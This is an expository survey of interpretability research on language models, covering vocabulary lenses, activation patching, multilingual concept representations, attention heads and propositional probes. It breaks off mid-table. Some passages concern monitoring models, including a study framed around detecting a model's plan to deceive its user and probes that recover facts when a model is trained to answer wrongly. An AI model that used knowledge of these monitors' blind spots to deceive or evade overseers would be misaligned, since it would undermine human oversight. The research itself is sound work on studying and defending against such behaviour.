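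Across the eight texts, the answers to the first two kinds of task followed the swap on essentially every trial, while continuation and switch detection hardly changed. The language's name was readable at similar rates in all four conditions, so no one could tell from the readouts alone in which conditions the word mattered.

The swap didn't change the activations within the passage itself. When the model continues the text, it can still attend to the Spanish words and get the language from them, so the experiment doesn't show that it would still continue in Spanish if the swap were made inside the passage. But the model could also have attended to those words when naming the language, and its answer followed the swapped direction instead. The two tasks therefore do differ, even if the experiment doesn't fully explain how continuation works.

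A broader test found a similar split. At each position, the researchers removed the ten strongest token directions across a band of layers, sparing words the model was likely to output next. In the heaviest version, accuracy fell almost to zero on multi-step questions but barely changed on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a text. Accuracy on arithmetic word problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

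Readouts may often show words for concepts the model isn't using. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to copy a sentence and named an unrelated concept elsewhere in the prompt. In most trials, naming the concept was enough to bring it to the top of the readout, and telling the model to concentrate on it added only a little. The researchers didn't test whether the concept affected anything, but copying the sentence doesn't require it.

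### A property in use without a readable word

A model can also use a property of a text without the word for that property appearing in the readout. In one set of examples, the model read the same passage after one of two questions. The first asked for the next word, which depended on some property of the text, and the second asked for the property itself. One passage called for an adjective next. When the question asked for the next word, the model correctly supplied "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" reached the readout's top ten at any position in the passage. When the question asked for the part of speech, adjective-related tokens appeared at three positions. Likewise, "past" never appeared while the model was continuing a passage in the past tense, but it did when the question was about when the events took place.

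Four more examples, on British spelling, register, grammatical number and tone, gave the same pattern. The property's name was readable at few or no positions until the model had to supply that name. The model's next word still suited the property every time, such as "colour" after a passage with British spelling.

A correct next word shows that the model is sensitive to tense, but the model might be picking up something narrower, such as the form of the previous verb. Gurnee and colleagues got separate evidence from a probe, which they built by taking the average difference between activations on past-tense and other sentences and removing the part along token directions. A real past-tense sentence raised the probe's reading by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. Information about tense can therefore be decoded from outside the token directions. The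 comparison didn't involve changing the probe's particular direction, so it is still an inference that the model relies on it.

When the model is told to imagine that a text has some property, the lens can show the property's name while the same probes still reflect the actual text. The researchers asked the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python, and ran similar tests for tense, part of speech and capital letters, with 24 texts for each. The instruction typically raised the imagined property's name in the lens by several standard deviations. The probes stayed within about one standard deviation of their normal values, whereas texts that really had the property moved them by three to six.

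Line length is a clearer case of a model using a concept, because the behaviour depends on a quantity. The model saw a passage broken into lines of roughly equal width. To continue it in the same format, the model had to track how many characters fit on a line. It did this well, but in the example passage no number token reached the readout's top three at any position.

The researchers then asked the model for the length of a line. It answered 46, and number tokens appeared at twenty positions. When they asked for the *first letter* of the number, it answered F, and number tokens appeared at even more positions, although the model never had to write a number. This makes it unlikely that the lens was only anticipating the output. When the researchers swapped every number in the forties for one in the sixties, the two answers changed to 65 and S, but the line break didn't move.

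Eleven passages gave the same overall result. However, the unchanged line break is weaker evidence than it seems. If the activation contains little of either number's direction, exchanging the two amounts barely changes it and should have no effect. The stronger evidence is that the model breaks lines accurately even when number words are absent from the readout, so it can track length in a form the lens doesn't display. It can also put the length into a readable form when the question calls for a number.

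### How much of a concept lies along token directions?

To study how the readable part of a concept's representation relates to the rest, Gurnee and colleagues first obtained a vector for the concept without using the lens. They recorded the activation just before the model answered a request to talk about the concept, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then approximated the vector as a weighted sum of sixteen token directions, with no negative weights. This approximation is the token-aligned part, and whatever is left is the remainder.

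The token-aligned part accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. Variance is proportional to squared length, so this part is about a quarter as long as the whole vector.

The researchers repeated the "think of a sport" swaps using each part separately. They also made a similar split for the unspoken steps in 90 multi-step prompts, using 25 token directions, and found that the token-aligned part held about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance.

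| What the swap used | New item among top five outputs (naming) | New answer ranked first (multi-step) |
|---|---|---|
| Pure token directions | 88% | 60% |
| Token-aligned part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the relevant token directions held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row is a control. Swapping the remainder might cause later layers to compute the new concept and write it along the token directions, where the model could then read it. To block this route, the researchers held the activation's amounts along the relevant token directions at their original values in every layer. Swapping the remainder then lost nearly all its effect, so most of that effect must have come through the token directions.

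The experiment doesn't establish that the concept is contained in the small readable part. One reason is that the naming test rescaled all the changes to the same size. The token-aligned part is naturally much shorter, so rescaling enlarged it roughly fourfold relative to the remainder. The 59 and 5 per cent therefore compare the two parts at equal size, not by how much each contributes when the model runs normally.

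The naming test also favours token directions, because the lens selects them for their effect on output words. The multi-step test is fairer, and the remainder did noticeably better on it before the control. Neither test covers tasks such as continuing a Spanish passage, where swapping the token direction made no difference. The model may rely heavily on the remainder in those tasks. The remainder could also contain facts and associations that belong to the concept but aren't needed to name it.

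It is safer to conclude that when a model names a concept or reasons with it in these tests, most of the concept's influence passes through the part a lens can read. We still don't know how much of the model's other processing depends on the part a lens can't read.

### Concepts without a one-token name

All these swaps need a token for the concept, and many concepts don't have one. The template lens avoids this problem because it has directions for whole words. Asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answered Russian, but after Gurnee and colleagues swapped the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven, it answered German. They couldn't produce this change with the directions for "tch" and "beeth", the first tokens of the two names. But someone has to choose the template lens's words in advance.

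*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) presents an alternative called Concept Lens. In the paper's example, the model has to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. It should think of a black hole before answering "event horizon". In Llama-3.1-8B, the Jacobian lens ranks "black" eighth, a word that would fit "black coffee" just as well. Averaging the directions for "black" and "hole" wouldn't solve the problem, because "black hole" and "hole black" would get the same vector.

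Concept Lens works in two stages:

1. It takes highly ranked tokens from an existing lens as possible first tokens, and has the model complete each of them with the original prompt in view. "Black" might become "black hole".
2. It places each candidate in a fixed text that tells the model to remember the concept and then states that the capital of France is Paris. The activations over the Paris sentence, minus their usual values, supply a direction for the candidate. Concept Lens converts this direction to the layer under study, compares it with the original activation, and ranks the candidate alongside ordinary tokens.

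The sentence about Paris is the same for every candidate, so differences between the resulting directions should come from the concept the model is retaining.

Gong and colleagues tested Concept Lens on five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, using 2,400 prompts that described a concept without naming it. They counted a success when the concept reached the top ten at any layer in a chosen middle band. Concept Lens succeeded in 36.6 per cent of cases on average with the Jacobian lens, and in 54.5 per cent with the R-lens, a variant intended to work better in early layers. A template lens with 38,400 entries succeeded in 21.7 per cent.

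Most of the template lens's disadvantage comes from its fixed list, which contained only 25.7 per cent of the concepts. When the researchers added the right concept to each method's candidates, the template lens ranked it in the top ten in 68 to 81 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Concept Lens, used with the Jacobian lens, did so in 80 to 99 per cent.

A more serious concern is that Concept Lens's first stage sees the prompt, so the model may get "black hole" from the description alone. Gong and colleagues removed the lens's clue and had the model propose concepts from only the prompt. With the R-lens used only for scoring, the success rate still averaged about 47 per cent over the five models, and on Qwen3.6-27B it was higher than with the clue. Finding the candidate therefore depends a good deal on the prompt.

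The second stage does depend on the activation. The researchers swapped activations between pairs of prompts about different concepts, keeping the candidates and their directions fixed. On Qwen3.6-27B, this cut the share of prompts whose own concept reached the top ten from 69 to 4 per cent. The ranking also reflects more than the first token. On fixed candidate lists that already included the right concept, the full method put it in the top ten 85 to 98 per cent of the time, compared with 40 to 64 per cent for a direction based on the first token alone.

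Replacing one concept with another along the new directions also brought the second concept's answer into the top ten in 28 to 61 per cent of trials, compared with at most 5 per cent for random directions. This is evidence from another research group and other models that readable directions can affect reasoning, although reaching the top ten is an easier standard than becoming the first choice.

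A low score is hard to interpret because the model may not represent a black hole even when the prompt implies one. It might go straight from the description to "event horizon", in which case a lens that doesn't display "black hole" would be right.

### Three ways a word and its use can relate

The experiments fall into a pattern that depends on whether the word is readable and whether the model uses what it stands for.

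| Pattern | Example | In the readout? | Effect of swapping the token direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present and used | "spider" when the model works out the number of legs | yes | the answer changes |
| Present but unused | "Spanish" when the model continues a Spanish passage | yes | little or none |
| Used but not readable | line length when the model breaks a line | no | none, and uninformative |

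The pattern applies to a word in a particular task and at a particular depth. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 sentences that implied a concept. For example, they gave it a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and asked it either to name the country or to name a country the sentence was *not* describing. They used 63 sentences for which the model normally did both tasks correctly, and removed the implied concept's token direction at different depths.

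Removing the direction for "France" in layers 75 to 92 made the model less likely to say "France", whether it was told to name the country or to avoid the word. This is the expected result if the direction in those layers represents a word the model is about to write. Removing it in layers 38 to 54 had little effect when the model was told to name the country, but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it was told to avoid the word. Removing the direction for a different concept from the same category had a much smaller effect. The model therefore needed the "France" direction in those earlier layers to avoid the word, but not to name the country.

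## Do models represent meanings separately from the words for them?

If a model represents the idea of a flower separately from the word "flower", that representation should stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. Translation is the largest such change. "Flower", "Blume" and "花" mean the same thing, but a detector for the English word would miss the other two.

### English words between other languages

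In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta. About 90 per cent of its training text was English and 0.13 per cent Chinese. One prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations and then asked for the Chinese for "fleur". The model correctly wrote "花", but in the middle layers the lens ranked "flower" first, even though the prompt contained no English.

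The experiment used words that are single tokens in both Chinese and English. In the first half of the layers, neither version had any noticeable probability. The English word's probability then rose sharply and declined, while the Chinese word's probability spiked only in the last five layers. This happened in all three sizes of the model.

Wendler and colleagues favor the interpretation that Llama-2's middle layers work with concepts that belong to no language but lie closer to English tokens, because the model saw so much English in training. A more obvious interpretation is that the model translates the French into English words and then the English into Chinese. Logit lens results are consistent with both. Suppose the direction for the flower concept has a dot product of 0.5 with the row for "flower" and 0.3 with the row for "花", and the activation contains ten units of that direction.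 The scores are then 5 and 3, which makes "flower" about seven times as probable as "花". A concept that is only slightly closer to English can therefore appear in the logit lens as an English word.

The geometry of the activations somewhat supports the concept reading. Wendler and colleagues measured how closely an activation lines up with the token directions as a whole, compared with how closely those directions line up with one another. In the largest model, this figure stayed around 20 per cent until layer 70 of 80, then rose to 30 per cent as the readout switched to Chinese. While the readout was in English, most of the activation therefore lay in directions that hardly affect the token scores. Those directions could hold a language-free concept, but they could equally hold context or something else.

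How English the middle layers look also depends on the tool used to read them. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because it tends to show the final, non-English output already at the middle layers. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compares the logit lens, the tuned lens and a probe that identifies which language's typical activations a given activation most resembles. On question-answering prompts in many languages, the logit lens gave far more weight to English, while the tuned lens and the probe favoured the language of the prompt.

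The languages that appear in a model's middle layers also depend on its training data. In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) ran the logit lens on 54 translation tasks in 13 languages. When translating from English to Chinese, Llama 3.1-8B showed mostly English in its middle layers, while a Llama-2 model with extra Chinese training showed mostly Chinese. Aya-23-8B, whose training data is more balanced, showed several languages at once, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target. English still ranked highest, but it was also the input language in this example.

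These results make it unlikely that English has a special role in language models generally. They don't settle whether models represent meanings separately from words, because a model trained mainly on Chinese could either translate into Chinese words or have concepts that lie near Chinese tokens.

### Moving the concept and the language separately

Activation patching goes further than a readout. It copies activations from one run of a model into another and checks how the output changes. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used it on Llama 2 7B as follows:

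1. Run a source prompt that asks for the German word for "book" in Italian, and save the vector at the last position after some layer.
2. Run a target prompt that asks for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese.
3. At the same layer of this second run, overwrite the vector at the last position with the saved one, and let the remaining layers run as usual.
4. Check which of four answers becomes probable: "book" or "lemon", in Italian or Chinese.

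The result, averaged over 200 pairs of prompts, depended on the layer.

| Layer of the patch | Most probable answer | What the saved vector changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese | nothing |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian | the output language |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian | the output language and the concept |

In layers 12 to 16, the last position already determines that the answer will be in Italian, but the model has not yet brought in the concept, which it then takes from the target prompt.

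The researchers got the remaining combination, "book" in Chinese, by instead patching the position of the word to be translated, from a chosen layer onwards. This worked if the patch started at about layer 15 or earlier.

So the concept and the output language can change independently. But the model might still have a separate German version of "book" and a mechanism for turning German concepts into Chinese words. Dumas and colleagues tested this by averaging. If the vector for a word is a sum of a concept part and a language part, then

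average over languages of v(book, language) = c(book) + average of the language parts

and the concept part comes through intact. If each language has its own version of the concept, the average is a mixture that corresponds to none of them, and translation should suffer. They averaged the vectors for the same concept from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian words. The probability of the correct Chinese word went *up*. Averaging over different prompts with the same two languages didn't help, so the gain came from mixing languages and not just from averaging out noise. Several other models, including Aya-23-8B, showed the same improvement.

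The averaged vectors also worked outside translation. When the researchers inserted one into a prompt asking for a definition, the model defined the concept about as well as it did when given the word itself, or slightly better.

This is good evidence against a separate representation for each language, but it doesn't fully exclude the possibility that the model represents meanings as English words. If the model had already turned all five words into the English "book", averaging their representations would do no harm either. The test words were also simple, mostly for things one can draw. Dumas and colleagues didn't try concepts tied to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

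In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) studied whole sentences, mainly in Gemma 3 4B. They looked for sentences that the model translates well between one pair of languages and badly between another, and patched the last vector from the good run into the bad one. As controls, they patched in a vector from a different sentence and a vector averaged over many sentences. Any improvement that only the matching sentence's vector produces must come from that sentence's content.

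When the good run was a translation into English, patching at layer 16 switched most outputs to English, and a vector from the wrong sentence did this just as well as one from the matching sentence. The matching vector began to work better only at layer 17. On a multiple-choice reading test, where chance is 25 per cent, accuracy with the matching vector also rose sharply, from 22 per cent at layer 16 to 71 per cent at layer 17, while the controls stayed near chance.

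The model therefore has a signal for producing English that doesn't depend on what the sentence says. Some of the English in middle-layer readouts may come from this default, though the experiment doesn't show what form the content takes when it appears a layer later. Other target languages were settled only at around layer 24, after the content. Dumas and colleagues had found that the output language was settled before the concept. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the order may vary, but both found that language and content are settled at different depths.

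### Heads that copy tokens and heads that copy meanings

An attention module consists of many heads working in parallel. Each head picks out earlier positions and copies some of their information forward. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy whole meanings instead of single tokens. Their test uses words that the model splits into several tokens, such as "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt contains a string of random tokens, then "waxwing", then the same random tokens again. Just before the word should reappear, a head that copies token by token should make "w" more likely as the next token. A head that carries the whole word should also make "ax" more likely as the token after that.

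They scored every head on 1,024 names of this kind, and separately on how well it copied random tokens. The best heads on one test were mostly different from the best on the other. Heads that copied whole words tended to attend to a word's last token, by which point the model has read the whole word, while heads that copied tokens attended to the next token.

The researchers then disabled the top heads of each type by replacing their outputs with averages. In Llama-2-7B, disabling the concept-copying heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms but left the copying of nonsense intact. Disabling the token-copying heads did the reverse. Copying ordinary English words survived both, since either route is enough. (The separation was less clear in Pythia-6.9B.)

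Llama-2-7B began to paraphrase sentences it was supposed to copy when 32 token-copying heads were disabled. It changed "in many cases have caught myself" to "I have caught myself many times". Llama-3-8B was given a short Python loop to copy and wrote an equivalent one-line expression instead.

Patching confirmed that the concept-copying heads carry something that isn't tied to one language. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of the top 80 from a prompt translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted them into a prompt translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model wrote "child" in Chinese. They also patched function-vector heads, whose outputs make a model perform the task illustrated by the examples in its prompt. When they moved these outputs from a French-to-English prompt to a German-to-Russian one, the model still translated the second prompt's word, but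 into English instead of Russian. The two sets of heads overlap, however, and in both Llama models the same head scored highest as a concept copier and as a function-vector head.

If different heads copy meanings and spellings, their weights should show where each kind of information lies in an activation. Each head applies a fixed matrix to what it reads and adds the result to the residual stream. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, summed the matrices of the top 80 concept-copying heads in Llama-2-7B and used the sum as a filter. They tested it on analogies, where the vector for Athens, minus Greece, plus China, should be closest to the vector for Beijing. The filter raised accuracy from 47 to 80 per cent.

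A filter built from token-copying heads worked better for changes of spelling, such as "coding" minus "code" plus "dance", which gives "dancing". Plural nouns worked with either filter, which makes sense because a plural differs from its singular in both meaning and spelling. Both filters worked just as well when only 256 of the 4,096 dimensions were kept. This suggests that an activation has a fairly compact part for meaning and another for spelling, and that raw activations mix them, though the two sets of dimensions may overlap.

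### Why the strongest lever need not be the most abstract

So far, the representation that stays the same when the language changes has also been one that affects the output. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that a representation can have one of these properties without the other. They studied seven relations between words, such as antonym, synonym and cause and effect, which they call concepts. They presented each relation in open-ended English questions, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice English questions. They tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

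They selected heads in two ways. To find heads with a causal effect, they scrambled the examples in a prompt so that no longer any consistent relation was visible, and then restored one head's normal output:

effect of a head = P(correct answer, with its output restored) − P(correct answer, without)

The sum of the outputs of the few best heads is a function vector.

To find invariant heads, they compared each head's outputs for every pair of prompts. A head scored well if its outputs were similar whenever two prompts involved the same relation, whatever the format. A concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring heads.

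In each of the four models, the two methods' top five heads had none in common, and their top 20 shared at most four. For the same relation, function vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly at right angles to those from multiple-choice prompts. Concept vectors grouped by relation, though they still carried some trace of the prompt format. This grouping is partly a result of the selection method, because the researchers chose heads for it.

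The steering experiment is a more independent test. The prompts mixed examples of one relation with English-to-French translations, and the model would normally continue translating. Opiełka and colleagues added a vector to push it towards the first relation instead. Here are the largest changes for the word "salty" in Llama 3.1 70B, with antonym vectors taken from each format. Before steering, "sweet" had a probability of 2 per cent.

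| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended, French | "su" and "dou", pieces of French words, +31 and +27 | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice, English | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly made the model open a bracket, as it would before giving a letter. Concept vectors had about the same effect regardless of the prompt format they came from. Across all the relations, however, function vectors usually had a larger effect than concept vectors when the formats matched.

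The more abstract representation has less effect on the output because the output is a specific token, which depends on more than the relation. To write "sweet", the model needs the relation (the opposite of "salty"), the language (English) and the answer format (a word, not a letter). A vector that combines all three determines more of the output than one that represents only "opposite". The test for causal effect measures the probability of the exact token, so it favours heads that supply all three.

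An abstract vector leaves out information, such as the output language, that the rest of the prompt must supply. When Opiełka and colleagues wrote the mixed prompts in Spanish, concept vectors from English prompts led the model to the Spanish antonym. In prompts without any examples, concept vectors had almost no effect. They seem to strengthen a relation that the prompt already suggests, whereas function vectors can introduce one. This helps explain why the concept heads scored so low in the causal test, where scrambling had removed the relation from the prompt. They still scored low with patching between formats, which again identified mainly the function-vector heads.

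It remains unclear what the concept heads do when nobody intervenes. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that they may detect the relation while the function-vector heads apply it, or that they may be a backup that normally contributes little. If they are a backup, the model mostly doesn't use its most abstract representation of "antonym" to produce antonyms. Either way, invariance alone doesn't show how much the model relies on a direction.

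### Where languages still make a difference

Single nouns and simple relations are the easiest cases for a shared representation. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) tested something much broader, the helpful-assistant character that a chat model has by default. For each of 31 languages, they took Qwen3-32B's average activation during normal answers and subtracted its average while playing other roles. They used translations of the same questions and role descriptions in every language.

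If the model had one language-independent direction for the assistant, the directions found in different languages should have been nearly the same. Two separate runs in English had a cosine similarity of 0.969 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). The other languages' similarity to English ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with an average of 0.743. Noise explains little of the gap for Swahili. Two Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886, and with that much noise, a shared direction should still give a similarity of about 0.93 between Swahili and English.

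The similarity was generally higher for languages with more text on the web. Chinese was an exception, at only 0.621 despite being one of the best-represented languages. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese persona may include an element of rule-following that the English one lacks, but they couldn't inspect the training data. Some of the differences may come from machine translation, which nobody checked by hand. The model's weaker role-playing in languages with little text may also contribute, although the pattern held when the researchers included answers in which it hadn't fully adopted the role. The differences had some practical effect, as steering away from the assistant direction produced slightly more harmful answers when the direction came from the conversation's language than when it came from English.

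Training on a second language can change how a model represents concepts in the first. *Double Trouble* (2026) compares models trained under matched conditions on English plus one other language. Depending on the other language, an English concept such as "wedding dress" can move towards opposite ends of a scale between two contrasting meanings.

A vocabulary readout can hide differences between directions. When Yoo and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to break each language's assistant direction down into token directions, the first token chosen was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 of the 31 languages, even though the assistant directions were often far apart.

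## Can a list of words express a proposition?

Suppose the top words in a readout are "spider", "legs" and "eight". The model may represent spiders as having eight legs, but the same words would also fit if it had just read that spiders *don't* have eight legs, or that a child thinks they do. The list names concepts without showing how they combine. This mattered little in the earlier experiments with the spider prompt, because the prompt made clear that the answer was a number of legs, and only the animal was left to identify. Someone monitoring a deployed model usually has no prompt that makes the relation between the words this clear.

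### What the list leaves out

Take the list "Maria", "Tom", "honest", "lied". All of these sentences fit it.

| Sentence | What the list leaves out |
|---|---|
| Maria was honest and Tom lied. | who did which |
| Tom was honest and Maria lied. | who did which |
| Maria never lied, and Tom was honest too. | the denial |
| Maria lied when she said that Tom was honest. | that Tom's honesty is only Maria's claim |
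| If Tom lied, then Maria was honest. | the "if" |

A longer list doesn't help much. If it includes "not", we still don't know which word "not" applies to. The scores don't help either, since they measure how strongly each word is present, not how the words relate. Comparing readouts at different positions may work better, because "honest" could rank highly at "Maria" and "lied" at "Tom". But the model might not store the link at the name's position, and if it is forming a plan it hasn't written down, the names may not be in the text.

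A single token can stand for a whole proposition when the context supplies the rest, as "yes" does after a question. Reading a proposition from the token this way depends on someone having asked the right question.

### Who deceives whom

A model's plan to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a user's plan to deceive the model, with the roles reversed. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) use this example in *A Bag of Concepts?* to explain why monitoring a model requires knowing who is deceiving whom. They tested whether the part of an activation that the Jacobian lens can read contains this information, a question Gurnee and colleagues had left open.

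The test used simpler sentences, 2,400 per model, about a doctor and a nurse, a teacher and a student, or a driver and a passenger. Either person could be the one acting, and the grammar varied (active, passive and so on) so that word order didn't reveal which one it was. At about three quarters of the model's depth, the researchers approximated each activation as a sum of 16 token directions and kept the remainder separate. They trained linear probes on each part to predict whether a given person was the one acting. The accuracies below are for activations at the end of the sentence, where guessing gives 50 per cent.

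| Probe reads | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B (instruction-tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Remainder | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random part of the same rank | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| Sum of 16 token directions | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

So almost all the decodable information about roles lay outside the part the lens displays. The near-perfect probes had seen the same pairs of people in training, so they don't establish that the model has a general direction for "the one acting". When Dawlah and colleagues trained probes on two pairs and tested them on the third, accuracy on the full activation dropped to about 28 per cent, well below chance. The token directions may also have been a poor list of the sentence's concepts, since the strongest were a mixture of noise and grammatical terms such as "noun" and "Passive".

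In the larger Gemma model, removing the ten strongest token directions at the person's position cut accuracy on questions about who did what from 99 to 74 per cent, while removing random directions made almost no difference. The model could still identify which person matched a description of a profession. The token directions therefore matter for roles in that model, even though a probe can't read the roles from them. Removing them caused no such drop in Qwen, and in the smaller Gemma model it reduced accuracy on both kinds of question.

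### Building statements from word detectors

If the roles are somewhere in the activation, a different tool might recover them. In an early example from 2021, *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* found that a linear readout of BART and T5, two older language models, could recover the current properties and relations of each entity in a text. But there are many propositions to cover, since sixty names and sixty countries alone give 3,600 statements of the form "this person lives in that country".

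Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, avoid this by detecting the words separately and then working out which belong together. For sixty names and sixty countries, they need only 120 word directions, plus a way to measure binding, the link a model makes between an entity and its attribute.

Their account of binding starts from an earlier finding by Feng and Steinhardt. In "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru", each activation is approximately a sum of two parts:

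activation at "Alice" = vector for Alice + binding vector for the first person

activation at "Laos" = vector for Laos + binding vector for the first country

If a researcher swaps the binding vectors of Alice and Bob, the model's answers place Alice in Peru, which was Bob's country in the prompt. The name and country vectors stay the same, so the output of a detector for those words would not change.

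To compare the binding of a name with that of a country, Feng and colleagues had to find the directions in which binding vectors lie. They did so as follows:

1. Move the two names' binding vectors to their midpoint, and do the same for the countries. The model can no longer tell who lives where and gives the right country a probability of about one half.
2. Add a small vector *x* to Alice's activation and a small vector *y* to that of Laos, and subtract the same vectors from Bob's and Peru's.
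3. Ask where each person lives, and call the average probability of the right answer *F(x, y)*.
4. Compute the matrix of second derivatives, H = ∂²F/∂x∂y. Its large entries show which changes to a name and a country restore the link when made together.

Exchanging only the 50 strongest of this matrix's 5,120 dimensions between two people switched their countries. This also worked in passages with three people, even though the researchers had derived the matrix from passages with two.

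The probe searches every position for names, countries, occupations and foods, and attaches each attribute to the name with the most similar binding. Feng and colleagues trained it on simple template sentences about two people, using Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2. They tested it on short stories with the same facts and on Spanish translations of those stories. For comparison, they asked the model about the facts directly.

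The table gives the share of passages with all six facts right and, after the slash, the average overlap between the reported and true facts (the number of facts in both sets divided by the number in at least one).

| Passages | Asking the model | Propositional probe |
|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 100% / 1.00 | 97% / 0.99 |
| Short stories | 93% / 0.98 | 55% / 0.90 |
| Stories in Spanish | 40% / 0.78 | 26% / 0.78 |
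| Template sentences, after "Always answer the opposite" | 7% / 0.49 | 98% / 0.99 |
| Short stories, after the same instruction | 4% / 0.48 | 55% / 0.90 |
| Stories in Spanish, model trained to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0% / 0.00 | 9% / 0.68 |

To measure how much the binding contributes, a control replaced the binding dimensions with 50 random ones. The overlap on template sentences was then 0.33, and the probe never got a whole passage right. A probe that found every word but got only half the links right would also score 0.33, since it would report six facts, three of them correct, and the reported and true facts together would make nine distinct facts. Guessing the links from a list of words would score roughly the same.

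The probe still recovered the passage's facts when the model gave wrong answers, as a monitor should. But this showed only that the model represented what the passage stated, not that it believed it. In a test on gender stereotypes, the probe's output was less biased than the model's answers but still biased, so a stereotype can apparently affect the binding as well as the answer.

The method also can't express negation. Given "Carol has never lived in Italy", it will either assign Italy to someone or leave it out. The probe treats any country as a place of residence, so it can't distinguish living in Italy from being born there. When a passage included three people, the similarity measure didn't clearly separate the second from the third.

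In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui find a small linear subspace in which each "cell" corresponds to one entity and one relation. The model retrieves the attribute from the matching cell. If this holds in ordinary text, a probe could in principle distinguish a person's residence from their birthplace.

### Belief, goal or supposition

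Even a perfect record of who did what would leave out the model's attitude. In an example from Chalmers, an AI system that represents that banks often deny loans to some group might believe that this happens, or might have it as a goal.

Chalmers uses the term "propositional interpretability" for the attempt to recover both the proposition and the attitude. Its long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's attitudes. In his chess example, the log contains the goal of winning, a judgment with 0.8 confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log is impossible, because anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. He suggests recording only the attitudes that are active or most important.

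A tool that listed every active concept would be at most a step towards this. Chalmers thinks it out of the question that every proposition has a direction of its own, so researchers would still need to find out how the model combines concepts. He finds the binding approach suggestive but far from open-ended. He also notes that probes have mostly dealt with something like belief, and it isn't obvious how to extend them to goals without independent knowledge of what the goals are. (None of this requires deciding whether a model has a mind. Chalmers allows a broader kind of attitude that even a thermostat can have.)

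What would it take for an internal state to count as a belief? Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** The state should mostly agree with the facts on subjects where we would expect the model to know them.
- **Coherence.** It should respect logic and paraphrase. If the model believes that the cup is to the right of the dog, it should also believe that the dog is to the left of the cup.
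- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading the state should work for cities, numbers and people.
- **Use.** The state should help determine what the model does.

Accuracy alone doesn't establish belief, because researchers can test it only on settled facts, and for those facts "true" coincides with "true and easy to check online" or "believed by most Westerners". Probes that had looked accurate also failed on negated statements. Researchers can test coherence even when they don't know the answer. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a system with beliefs shouldn't be confident that it is both even and odd. However, a model could also coherently represent many things other than its own beliefs, including what most Westerners believe. The conditions are more convincing together, and a vocabulary readout of "True" doesn't by itself meet any of them.

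### Do truth probes respond to premises?

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested coherence across sentences by putting a premise before a hypothesis and measuring how a truth probe's score for the hypothesis changed. One set of examples came from school science questions, and another from descriptions of pictures that the model couldn't see. For example, a premise might describe four children playing in water, followed by the hypothesis that the children are wet. The input labeled each premise as correct or incorrect.

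The probes did respond. A logistic regression probe on Llama-2-7B, trained with premises that the text called correct, had an average score of about 0.5 without a premise.

| Text calls the premise | Science, premise supports hypothesis | Science, premise contradicts it | Pictures, premise supports hypothesis | Pictures, premise contradicts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
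| Incorrect | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.22 |

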